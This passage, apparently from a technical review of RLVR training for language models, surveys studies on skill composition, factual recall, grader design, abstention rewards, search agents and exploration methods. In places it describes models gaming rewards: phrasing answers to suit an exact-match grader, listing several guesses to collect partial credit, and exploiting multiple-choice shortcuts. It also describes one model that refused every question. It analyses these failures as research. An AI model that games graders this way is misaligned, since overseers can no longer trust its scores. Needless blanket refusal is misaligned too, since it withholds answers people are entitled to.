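In the rewrite grammar, a shortcut always involves the same letters, so the model could have memorised it as a fixed string. To test for this, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through a series of gates. An XOR gate, written ⊕, outputs true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Y ⊕ Y is therefore always false, and X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) is X. A solution that removes one gate per line takes two lines to reach X, while a shortcut takes one.

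Arbitrary symbols stood for the gates, so the model could not use what it already knew about XOR or AND. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it the meaning of the symbols and how to remove one gate at a time. GRPO then rewarded only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the model on 40 circuits that could be solved one gate at a time within the limit, and on 160 that required it to use one to four fewer lines.

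The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 shorter problems but rarely solved the others, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 27 of the 40 circuits that required saving one line, 20 that required saving two, 6 that required saving three and 4 that required saving four. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut, and none contained an invalid step.

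The variable names changed from problem to problem, so a memorised string would not have worked. The table shows how often the trained model correctly used each shortcut on circuits where that shortcut applied. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
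| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model had seen none of these shortcuts during fine-tuning. It learned X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X although no training problem required it, probably because this shortcut works like the first two. In all three, one part of the expression is always true or always false, so it can be removed. The model never used the last shortcut, absorption, which works for a different reason.

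### Combining functions a model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes adjacent duplicate letters, which turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another removes vowels, which turns "tiheas" into "ths".

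Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. The model solved problems with the function definitions in the prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the next stage, the prompts contained only the function names. The researchers divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on one set, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other.

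| Training in the next stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but barely helped with combinations. When the training data included pairs, the model also improved on longer combinations it had never practised, reaching about 15% accuracy on combinations of four functions.

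Reinforcement learning also changed the types of mistakes the model made. On problems with three functions, the fine-tuned starting model ignored at least one function in more than half of its responses, and most of its other errors came from misinterpreting how the functions were combined. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model no longer ignored functions, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

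Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k comparisons can miss this kind of learning if they mix easy and hard problems. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model shrank with more attempts, as in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues. On problems with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts.

The ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle from earlier sections. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through fine-tuning solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on single string functions and pairs of them, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. Training on single string functions alone raised the score only to about 20%. A model that hadn't learned the Countdown basics failed completely, even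 if it combined string functions well.

Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Llama's pre-training may have included many examples of nested functions, so reinforcement learning could have strengthened behavior the model had already learned. They avoid this problem with their own grammar because they generated all the pre-training data.

### When combining skills fails

Results from other studies differ on how much practice with combinations a model needs. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed problems that needed both. The training data contained no combinations, so this agrees with the result for single string functions.

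DELTA reports a different result on a physics task, in which the model had to write a program that predicts the position of an object bouncing inside a polygon. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems from six families, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container. The model already solved a few of these problems, so they used an all-or-nothing reward from the start. The success rate on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to about 70%.

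| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Two complications at once | 60–70% |
| Motion that repeats exactly | Near 0% |

The model solved almost none of the two-complication problems before training, and its training included no such combinations. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code than in mathematics, because a program for gravity and one for a moving container can often be merged part by part, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect two skills.

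The last row shows how the model handles a qualitatively different case, in which certain starting conditions make the object bounce back and forth in a pattern that repeats forever. Sun and colleagues attribute the model's failure on these cases to the need for a new solution strategy. However, a fully accurate simulation should also get them right, so the model's programs may have been too inaccurate.

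*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine more skills at once, but only if the model had already learned to combine some. The task was to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. When fine-tuning had included chains of two, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper notes the tension between this finding and the string-function results. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while the chains here had at least three problems.

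Training on pairs also helped with longer chains of ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, and trained models on these pairs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

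The structure of a combination, as well as its length, affects how well a model learns it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models learned balanced Countdown solutions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones. Even after training, the models remained unreliable on expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

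### What a whole run can reach

In both the grammar and circuit tasks, the trained model solved some problems within 16 attempts that the starting model had failed to solve in 1,024. A training run can therefore go beyond what the starting model is observed to solve, even though each update can directly reinforce only the attempts in its batch.

A training run can build a new procedure from sampled parts because it does not have to find the whole solution at once. If a problem needs two shortcuts and the model uses each independently in 1% of attempts, both appear together in only 1 attempt in 10,000. If training on easier problems that need just one of the shortcuts raises each rate to 50%, both will appear together in a quarter of attempts. Partial credit can help in a similar way, by making partly correct programs more common until the model produces some complete ones.

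The initial rate of full solutions is less certain. If the DELTA measurement covered the 100 test problems, it included 12,800 attempts, and finding no successes would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 1 in 4,300. The training run then drew hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the model may have been able to write correct programs from the beginning, but only rarely. Correct programs were still too rare for all-or-nothing reward to work by itself, since the run that used only that reward made no progress.

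The failures show that sampled parts help only when the model can build the needed procedure from them. On PREPEND, programs that passed more tests did not develop into programs that passed them all. In the circuit task, absorption would have applied to 11 of the test problems, but the shortcuts rewarded during training were too different from it to help.

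## What sampling decides in question answering

A program that fails its tests may still contain most of a working solution, and training can build on the parts that work. Short factual answers rarely have such parts. If the question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, any name other than "Michio Sugeno" is entirely wrong. The model can't work out the answer, because nothing in the question implies it. If pre-training left no trace of the fact, the model can produce it only by a lucky guess.

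### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original article up to the point where the fact appeared. To test recall, they asked four questions about each fact without the article, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might know where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band when given only the venue.

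The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. The study's definitions widen the gap between storage and recall somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Even so, RLVR seems to have room to improve factual answers without adding any facts.

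### Training recall without reasoning

Yang and colleagues tested this by training three models to give a single short answer with no reasoning. They used GRPO with five attempts per question and eight passes through up to 10,000 questions, and a language model judged the answers. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so that memorised answers would not inflate the scores. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions.

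The table compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers and with online rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly sampled five answers per question and trained on one of the correct ones.

| Model and test set | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 36.7% | 46.4% |
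| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.9% | 57.7% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Natural Questions | 22.8% | 25.4% | 25.3% | 36.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B, PopQA | 21.1% | 25.7% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B, SimpleQA | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.4% | 51.8% | 53.7% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 21.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 34.1% |
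| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 17.0% | 22.1% | 21.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

GRPO did best on every benchmark except SimpleQA. With supervised fine-tuning, the model quickly memorised the training answers, which helped little on other questions. Yang and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead over rejection fine-tuning to GRPO's use of wrong answers. GRPO may also do better because rejection fine-tuning keeps training the model on answers it already gives reliably, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from questions on which every attempt succeeds.

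The gain extended to a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, which improved from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Taking the most common of 32 answers from an untrained model barely helped, since that is usually the answer the model was already most likely to give.

Some of the measured gain may come from clearer phrasing. Yang and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators on 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after. The judge wrongly rejected 11 of 56 correct answers from before training but only 5 of 64 from after. Accuracy on these outputs rose from 45% to 59% by the judge's count, but from 56% to 64% by the annotators'. The sample is too small to show how much of the overall gain comes from fewer wrong rejections.

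### Questions the model never answered in 128 attempts

Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among test questions that a model at first got wrong under greedy decoding, training fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 correct answers in the sample, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6–13% of those with none. On Natural Questions, the model solved about as many questions in one or two attempts after training as in 16 or 32 attempts before it. The gap between the model before and after training was much smaller at 256 attempts, so most of the improvement came from sharpening, or making correct answers that the model could already produce more likely.

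They then sorted the training questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions in the same way and trained separate models on subsets of equal size. The table shows how much of the gain from the full training set each subset recovered on average.

| Correct answers in 128 attempts before training | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 0 and 3 to 64 combined | 100% |

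Questions with no correct sampled answer made up about 18% of the data but were the most useful subset. Training on these hardest questions alone can produce most of the gain. Each subset's share of the gain comes from a separate run, so the shares are not parts of a single run's gain.

Questions that the model failed 128 times can still teach it something, because its success rate on them could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. If these questions make up 18% of a set of 10,000, there are 1,800 of them, and eight passes with five attempts each give 72,000 attempts. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, the run would find about 72 correct answers, and each would raise the chance of finding that answer again on the next pass. The reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily, as expected if training was reinforcing rare successes.

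Easy questions offer less to learn from, because all five attempts often succeed.

It is less clear why practice on one set of facts improves recall of others. The model may learn to favour less obvious answers over its usual first guess, or learn what kind of answer a question calls for. Yang and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activations to find out.

### Why SimpleQA did not improve

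None of the methods made a meaningful difference on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues attribute this to scarce rewards, because the models began at around 4 or 5% and the training set had only 2,000 questions. The few successes probably came mostly from questions the models already answered reliably.

Scarce rewards during training can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on the other datasets earned plenty of rewards and improved on test questions from each other's datasets, but they made little progress on SimpleQA. Models of this size may not have stored most of the facts SimpleQA asks about, which were hard even for GPT-4. Natural Questions draws on Wikipedia, so a question there that a model gets wrong in all 128 attempts is more likely to concern a fact it has stored.

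### Reasoning towards a stored fact

Reasoning can help a model recall an isolated fact, even though it cannot derive one. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k at every k up to 100, and sometimes nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as needing several steps benefited no more than simple ones.

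Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Very long filler helped less, and filler never matched real reasoning.

The rest came largely from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues took a short list of facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the list in the prompt. With reasoning switched off, this recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. The model can also make up facts, and reasoning that contained false ones was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

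Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used RLVR to train this kind of reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, with eight attempts at each TriviaQA question. They scored the answer but not the reasoning. An exact match earned 1 point, a longer answer containing the reference earned 0.5, and a badly formatted answer lost 0.1.

They scored the results both by exact match and by a looser rule, in which a language model extracted one answer from the reply and a program checked whether that answer contained the reference answer. The fine-tuned model in the table learned from the starting model's correct reasoning.

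| Test set | Exact match, before / after RLVR | Looser rule, before | Looser rule, fine-tuned | Looser rule, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% / 63.6% | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% / 18.2% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (needs two or more facts) | 7.5% / 17.0% | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% / 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

On Natural Questions, the exact-match score tripled while the looser score rose by only 4.2 points, so the model had mainly learned to phrase its answers in the form the grader accepted. The smaller gains in the looser score are better evidence of improved recall. On SimpleQA, RLVR barely outperformed fine-tuning.

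The reasoning grew only slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt did not find it consistently better. Where the trained model succeeded and the original had failed, it often just gave the right answer sooner. Training may have improved how the model chooses among possible answers more than how it recalls facts.

### Graders that reject good answers or reward guesses

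Exact matching can teach a model to avoid correct answers. Suppose one of eight attempts gives the bare name "Michio Sugeno", six give it in a full sentence, and one names someone else. An exact-match grader accepts only the first, so GRPO gives the six correct sentences and the wrong name the same advantage, −0.38. If all the correct attempts are full sentences, no attempt earns a reward, and the model learns nothing from having recalled the fact. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, all three models did better with the judge than with exact matching. OLMo-2-7B reached 24.2% on Natural Questions with exact matching and 36.9% with the judge.

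Giving half credit to an answer that contains the reference answer reduces this problem but can encourage the model to list several guesses. If the model's best guess is right 30% of the time and a list of five names contains the right answer 70% of the time, the list earns 0.35 points on average and the single name earns 0.30. Ma and Hewitt's looser scoring rule extracts one answer so that such lists don't inflate the test results.

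Multiple-choice questions make lucky successes common. With four options, eight random guesses include at least one correct answer 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). With ten options, the figure is 57%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance that faulty reasoning leads to the right option as a mixture of guessing and preference:

λ/n + (1 − λ)s

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s measures how strongly the model favours the right option despite its faulty reasoning. With four options, λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, faulty reasoning leads to the right option 42.5% of the time.

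When faulty reasoning leads to the correct option, GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. The effect of random luck tends to cancel out over many questions because luck favors no particular line of reasoning. But a shortcut that works reliably, such as ruling out options that look out of place, keeps being reinforced. More plausible wrong options make such shortcuts less effective.

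### Rewards for "I don't know"

When a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. GRPO makes "I don't know" less likely, along with the errors, whenever a group contains at least one correct answer. If no answer in the group is correct, all the rewards are equal and nothing changes, so training never directly reinforces "I don't know".

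*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model answers wrongly in five of eight attempts and says "I don't know" in the other three, each "I don't know" gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer gets −0.77.

The reward for "I don't know" sets how sure the model should be before it answers. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a on Llama-3.1-8B, using CRAG, a set of questions with retrieved web pages. The percentages of correct answers below are calculated from their reported scores.

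| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct ones by about one point. The next step reduced correct answers by 6.1 points but wrong ones by only 3.6. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward could reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

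A strict grader is especially harmful here because it penalizes correct answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule, the model they were training declined to answer about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right.

The three-way reward can make a model abstain too often, even with a good judge. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared rewards on Natural Questions with no documents for the model to consult.

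| Model and reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Correct or not | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Correct or not | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

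Training with the ordinary reward eliminated "I don't know" replies in both models. Qwen had previously given that reply 32.5% of the time. After training, its share of correct answers rose by 14 percentage points and its share of errors by 18.5.

Some loss of accuracy under the three-way reward is intended, since a model should decline a question it would get right only 30% of the time. But Gao and colleagues also found what they call an abstention trap. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and refusals, and all of these groups push the model towards refusing. With the smallest batches they tried, Llama soon refused every question, which made all rewards equal and stopped learning.

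The method rewards "I don't know" only when no attempt in the group is correct. The first stage applies this rule to half the questions and the ordinary reward to the rest, to let the model practise answering without losing the ability to decline. The second stage applies the rule to every question.

The starting model replied "I don't know" 6% of the time. After a first stage with only the ordinary reward, it stopped doing so. The second stage would have rewarded this useful reply, but none of the model's attempts contained it, so training could not reinforce it and it never came back.

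Another approach is to have the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1 with each answer. Wei and colleagues describe one such reward, from a method called RLCR:

R = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating its true confidence. It still answers every question, so someone has to decide which confidence levels are too low to use.

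### Searching documents instead of memory

A search tool lets a model look up information it lacks, so it has to sample a useful query rather than the fact itself. Suppose a model would produce Sugeno's name from memory once in a million attempts. If, with search, it writes a query that finds the right page in 5% of attempts and then reads the name off that page 90% of the time, it succeeds in 4.5% of attempts.

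In the CRAG experiments, training with the ordinary correct-or-not reward raised Llama's accuracy from 40.1% to 42.8% when it answered from memory, and from 48.8% to 60.3% when it had retrieved documents.

In *KARL* (2026, unrelated to Gao and colleagues' method of the same name), Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, a large open model, to search document collections over many steps. The agent writes queries, reads the passages they return, and summarises its history when the text grows too long. Databricks generated training questions from the documents, sampled eight attempts at each, and discarded questions on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. It then used a large stored batch of attempts to fit the model to the KL-regularised optimum, instead of using GRPO.

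One version was trained for three rounds on TREC-Biogen, where the agent writes reports on biomedical questions and a grader measures how many of the required points each report covers. Its average score rose from 66.0 to 85.0. Databricks also found that one attempt by the trained model matched the starting model's best of eight, and its best of two exceeded the starting model's best of sixteen.

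*KARL* interprets this as the trained model solving, in two attempts, problems that the starting model could not solve in sixteen. But the scores give partial credit, so a model could produce the same result by covering nine of ten points where it used to cover eight, on questions it could already largely answer. The test set was also small, at 65 questions, and Databricks used examples from it to generate the training questions, although it removed near-duplicates.

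BrowseComp-Plus gives more direct evidence, because each question has one answer that is either right or wrong. The starting model failed some generated questions in all 16 attempts, and a version trained on this task solved 37.2% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Databricks had excluded these questions from training, so the model had not simply learned their answers. But the evidence of expansion in the strict sense is weak, because chance could account for some of the change. A model with a success rate of up to about 17% on a question could plausibly fail it 16 times in a row.

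The improvement seems to come more from better search and better use of documents than from new knowledge stored in the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, an agent trained on both tasks found 37% more distinct documents than the starting model. Accuracy also rose from 53% to 71% on 87 questions for which every version found all the necessary documents. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the number of searches the agent made after finding all the evidence fell from 134 to 57.

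Much of the gain came from better summaries. Databricks let one model search and another summarise the history, and measured accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model that searches | Starting model summarises | Trained model summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Replacing only the searcher added 2 points, while replacing only the summariser added 10. The trained agent had learned what to keep from the pages it read.

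Memorised facts probably contributed little to the agents' correct answers. The agents sometimes answered correctly without finding any of the documents listed as evidence, but Databricks inspected these cases and found that the answers came from other relevant documents. Accuracy was almost the same when the search tool used a different retrieval model (57.0% and 56.8%), so the agent had not merely adapted to one tool.

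The skills carried over only partly to other kinds of search. The agent trained on both tasks improved its average score on them from 55.4 to 69.4, but its average on four other search tasks rose only from 51.2 to 53.7. It also gave up early more often than the starting model. On one question about sports statistics, it had found the necessary figures but kept searching for a ready-made total, then stopped after 13 queries without an answer. Databricks suggests that the agent may have learned to associate short searches with success.

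## Methods for widening the range of attempts

Ordinary RLVR often leaves a model with fewer approaches to a problem than it started with. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the rewards, the training problems, the prompts, the source of the attempts or the amount of sampling. Many of these methods beat ordinary RLVR at pass@k, but that may only mean they reduced pass@k by less. A method widens the range of problems a model can solve only if pass@k at large k also exceeds the starting model's.

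### Adding entropy to the advantage

The traditional way to encourage exploration is an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy of the next-token probabilities to the training objective. This pushes the model to spread probability more evenly across tokens. The bonus's weight is hard to set. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, tried weights of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. The largest could make the model collapse, and with the smaller ones performance could still decline as training went on.

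Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, instead add an entropy term to the advantage of each token:

A′ₜ = Aₜ + min(α Hₜ, |Aₜ|/κ)

The term added to the advantage is αHₜ, capped at |Aₜ|/κ, where Hₜ is the entropy at token t. With GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2. Training treats the term as a fixed number, so it changes the size of an update without directly pushing entropy up. The cap prevents the term from turning a negative advantage positive. When a token is one of two equally likely options, the entropy is 0.69 and the added term is 0.28, so an advantage of +1 becomes +1.28 and −1 becomes −0.72. Training therefore reinforces uncertain choices more after a success and penalizes them less after a failure.

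Cheng and colleagues trained only on mathematics. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test set | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@256 | 66.7% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023, pass@128 | 90.4% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| MATH500, pass@16 | 88.8% | 65.4% | 74.0% |

The term recovered half of the drop GRPO had caused on AIME 2024 and about a third of the drop on MATH500. The gain over the starting model on AIME 2025 was a single problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary GRPO already beat the starting model on all four benchmarks, and the term raised three of the scores further but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 83.3% to 80.0%.

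After 2,000 steps, entropy was lower with the method's term (0.17 nats) than without it (0.34), because reinforcing a successful but uncertain token more strongly makes the model more certain of that token. Responses did become longer and included more checking, so the term seems to encourage longer reasoning more than varied attempts.

### Rewarding rare correct attempts

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs in a group. To counter this, they rank the attempts from 0 for the most likely to G − 1 for the least likely, and reduce the reward of likely successes:

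Rᵢ = R(x, yᵢ) × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rankᵢ)/G)

Suppose that, of eight attempts, only the most likely and the least likely succeed. GRPO would normally give both an advantage of +1.73. With the new reward, the likely one gets +1.42 and the unlikely one +2.00. A wrong proof still earns no reward, however unlikely it is.

On 200 held-out theorems, ordinary GRPO did better than the starting model with few attempts and worse with many. Training on about 11,000 theorems with the full recipe of He and colleagues raised pass@32 from 78.3% to 84.3% and pass@128 from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a harder public test set, pass@128 rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%. The new reward slightly lowered accuracy at one and two attempts.

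Besides the new reward, the recipe used a stronger KL penalty and two rounds of updates per batch instead of one. The stronger penalty by itself prevented the decline at high k but did not produce a substantial gain. The first round of updates pushes likely successes up to the clip limit, so the second acts on the rarer ones. In a smaller run, ordinary GRPO found proofs for 7,860 of 9,600 training theorems. With the stronger penalty, two rounds of updates raised this to 8,008, and the new reward with one round raised it to 8,023. The second round added about 70 seconds per batch, and training became unstable at four rounds.

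An attempt can also be unlikely just because of its wording. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, therefore ask a larger language model to sort each group of attempts by overall strategy. They then divide each attempt's advantage by a power of the number of attempts that share its strategy:

A′ᵢ = Aᵢ / fᵢ^α

where fᵢ is that number and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a success that shares its strategy with five other attempts keeps a sixth of its advantage, while a success with a unique strategy keeps all of it. The same division applies to failures. One failed attempt at a new strategy therefore receives a larger penalty than each failure of a common one, which could discourage strategies that need practice before they work.

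Hu and colleagues tested the method on question answering as well as mathematics and physics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 medical cases and tested it on 897 others. Averaged over all k from 1 to 256, pass@k was 68.2% for the starting model, 68.6% after GRPO and 69.0% with their method. On AIME, GRPO lowered the average from 30.2% to 27.3%, while their method raised it to 33.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, their method only matched the starting model at 29.1%. The judge was a 72-billion-parameter model, ten times the size of the one in training.

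GRPO's baseline can also cancel some or all of a bonus for variety. If a group contains two attempts and both receive a bonus for differing, the bonus is the same for both, so subtracting the group mean removes it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO keeps less than half of any bonus based on comparing pairs of attempts, and that larger groups do not remove the bias. The paper derives a correction that restores the true gradient.

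### Rewarding a set of attempts for its best member

Ordinary RLVR rewards each attempt separately, which amounts to training for pass@1. Training for pass@k instead rewards a set of k attempts together:

R_set = max(R₁, …, R_k)

Every attempt in the set, including the failures, receives the set's advantage. A set of eight different guesses with one success therefore receives the same reward as eight copies of a correct answer.

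Chen and colleagues derived the average advantage over all possible sets of k that can be drawn from N attempts. If c of the N attempts succeed, the average reward of a set is

R̄ = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

This is the pass@k estimator from the first section. The advantages are

A_success = (1 − R̄) / √(R̄(1 − R̄))

A_failure = (1 − R̄ − C(N−c−1, k−1) / C(N−1, k−1)) / √(R̄(1 − R̄))

The next table compares them with GRPO's for N = 8 and k = 4.

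| Successes in 8 | GRPO, success / failure | Pass@4 training, success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 |

Once fewer than four attempts at a problem fail, every set of four contains a success, so the problem no longer affects training. Training therefore does less to make reliable solutions more reliable. All the advantages also shrink as k grows, which slows learning, though Chen and colleagues could offset this with a higher learning rate.

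They tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 / pass@k | Qwen2.5-32B, pass@1 / pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| Pass@k training | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| Pass@k training, then ordinary RLVR | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

The smaller model gained far more. Much of its improvement in the last row came from the cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The larger model had already reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary RLVR, so it had less room to improve. On KORBench, a reasoning test outside the training tasks, ordinary RLVR barely changed the smaller model's pass@k (45.9% before, 45.6% after), while pass@k training raised it to 63.5%.

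Since failures can share in a set's reward, the benefit might have come simply from punishing mistakes less. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving randomly chosen failures a full reward during ordinary training. The more failures they rewarded, the worse performance became.

Pass@k training can lower pass@1. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with the gradient. For a problem with success rate p, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by

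w(p) = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 8, the weight is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. The weight is never negative, so on a single problem both objectives push the model in the same direction. They can conflict only when a change that raises the model's success rate on one problem lowers it on another.

Suppose a small change to the model would raise its success rate by 0.25 points on each of two problems it solves about half the time, and lower it by 0.01 points on one problem it rarely solves. Training for pass@1 favors the change because the net gain is 0.49 points. Under pass@8, the gain counts for only 0.03 points and the loss for 0.07, so training pushes the model in the opposite direction and makes it less reliable on the two problems it solves half the time.

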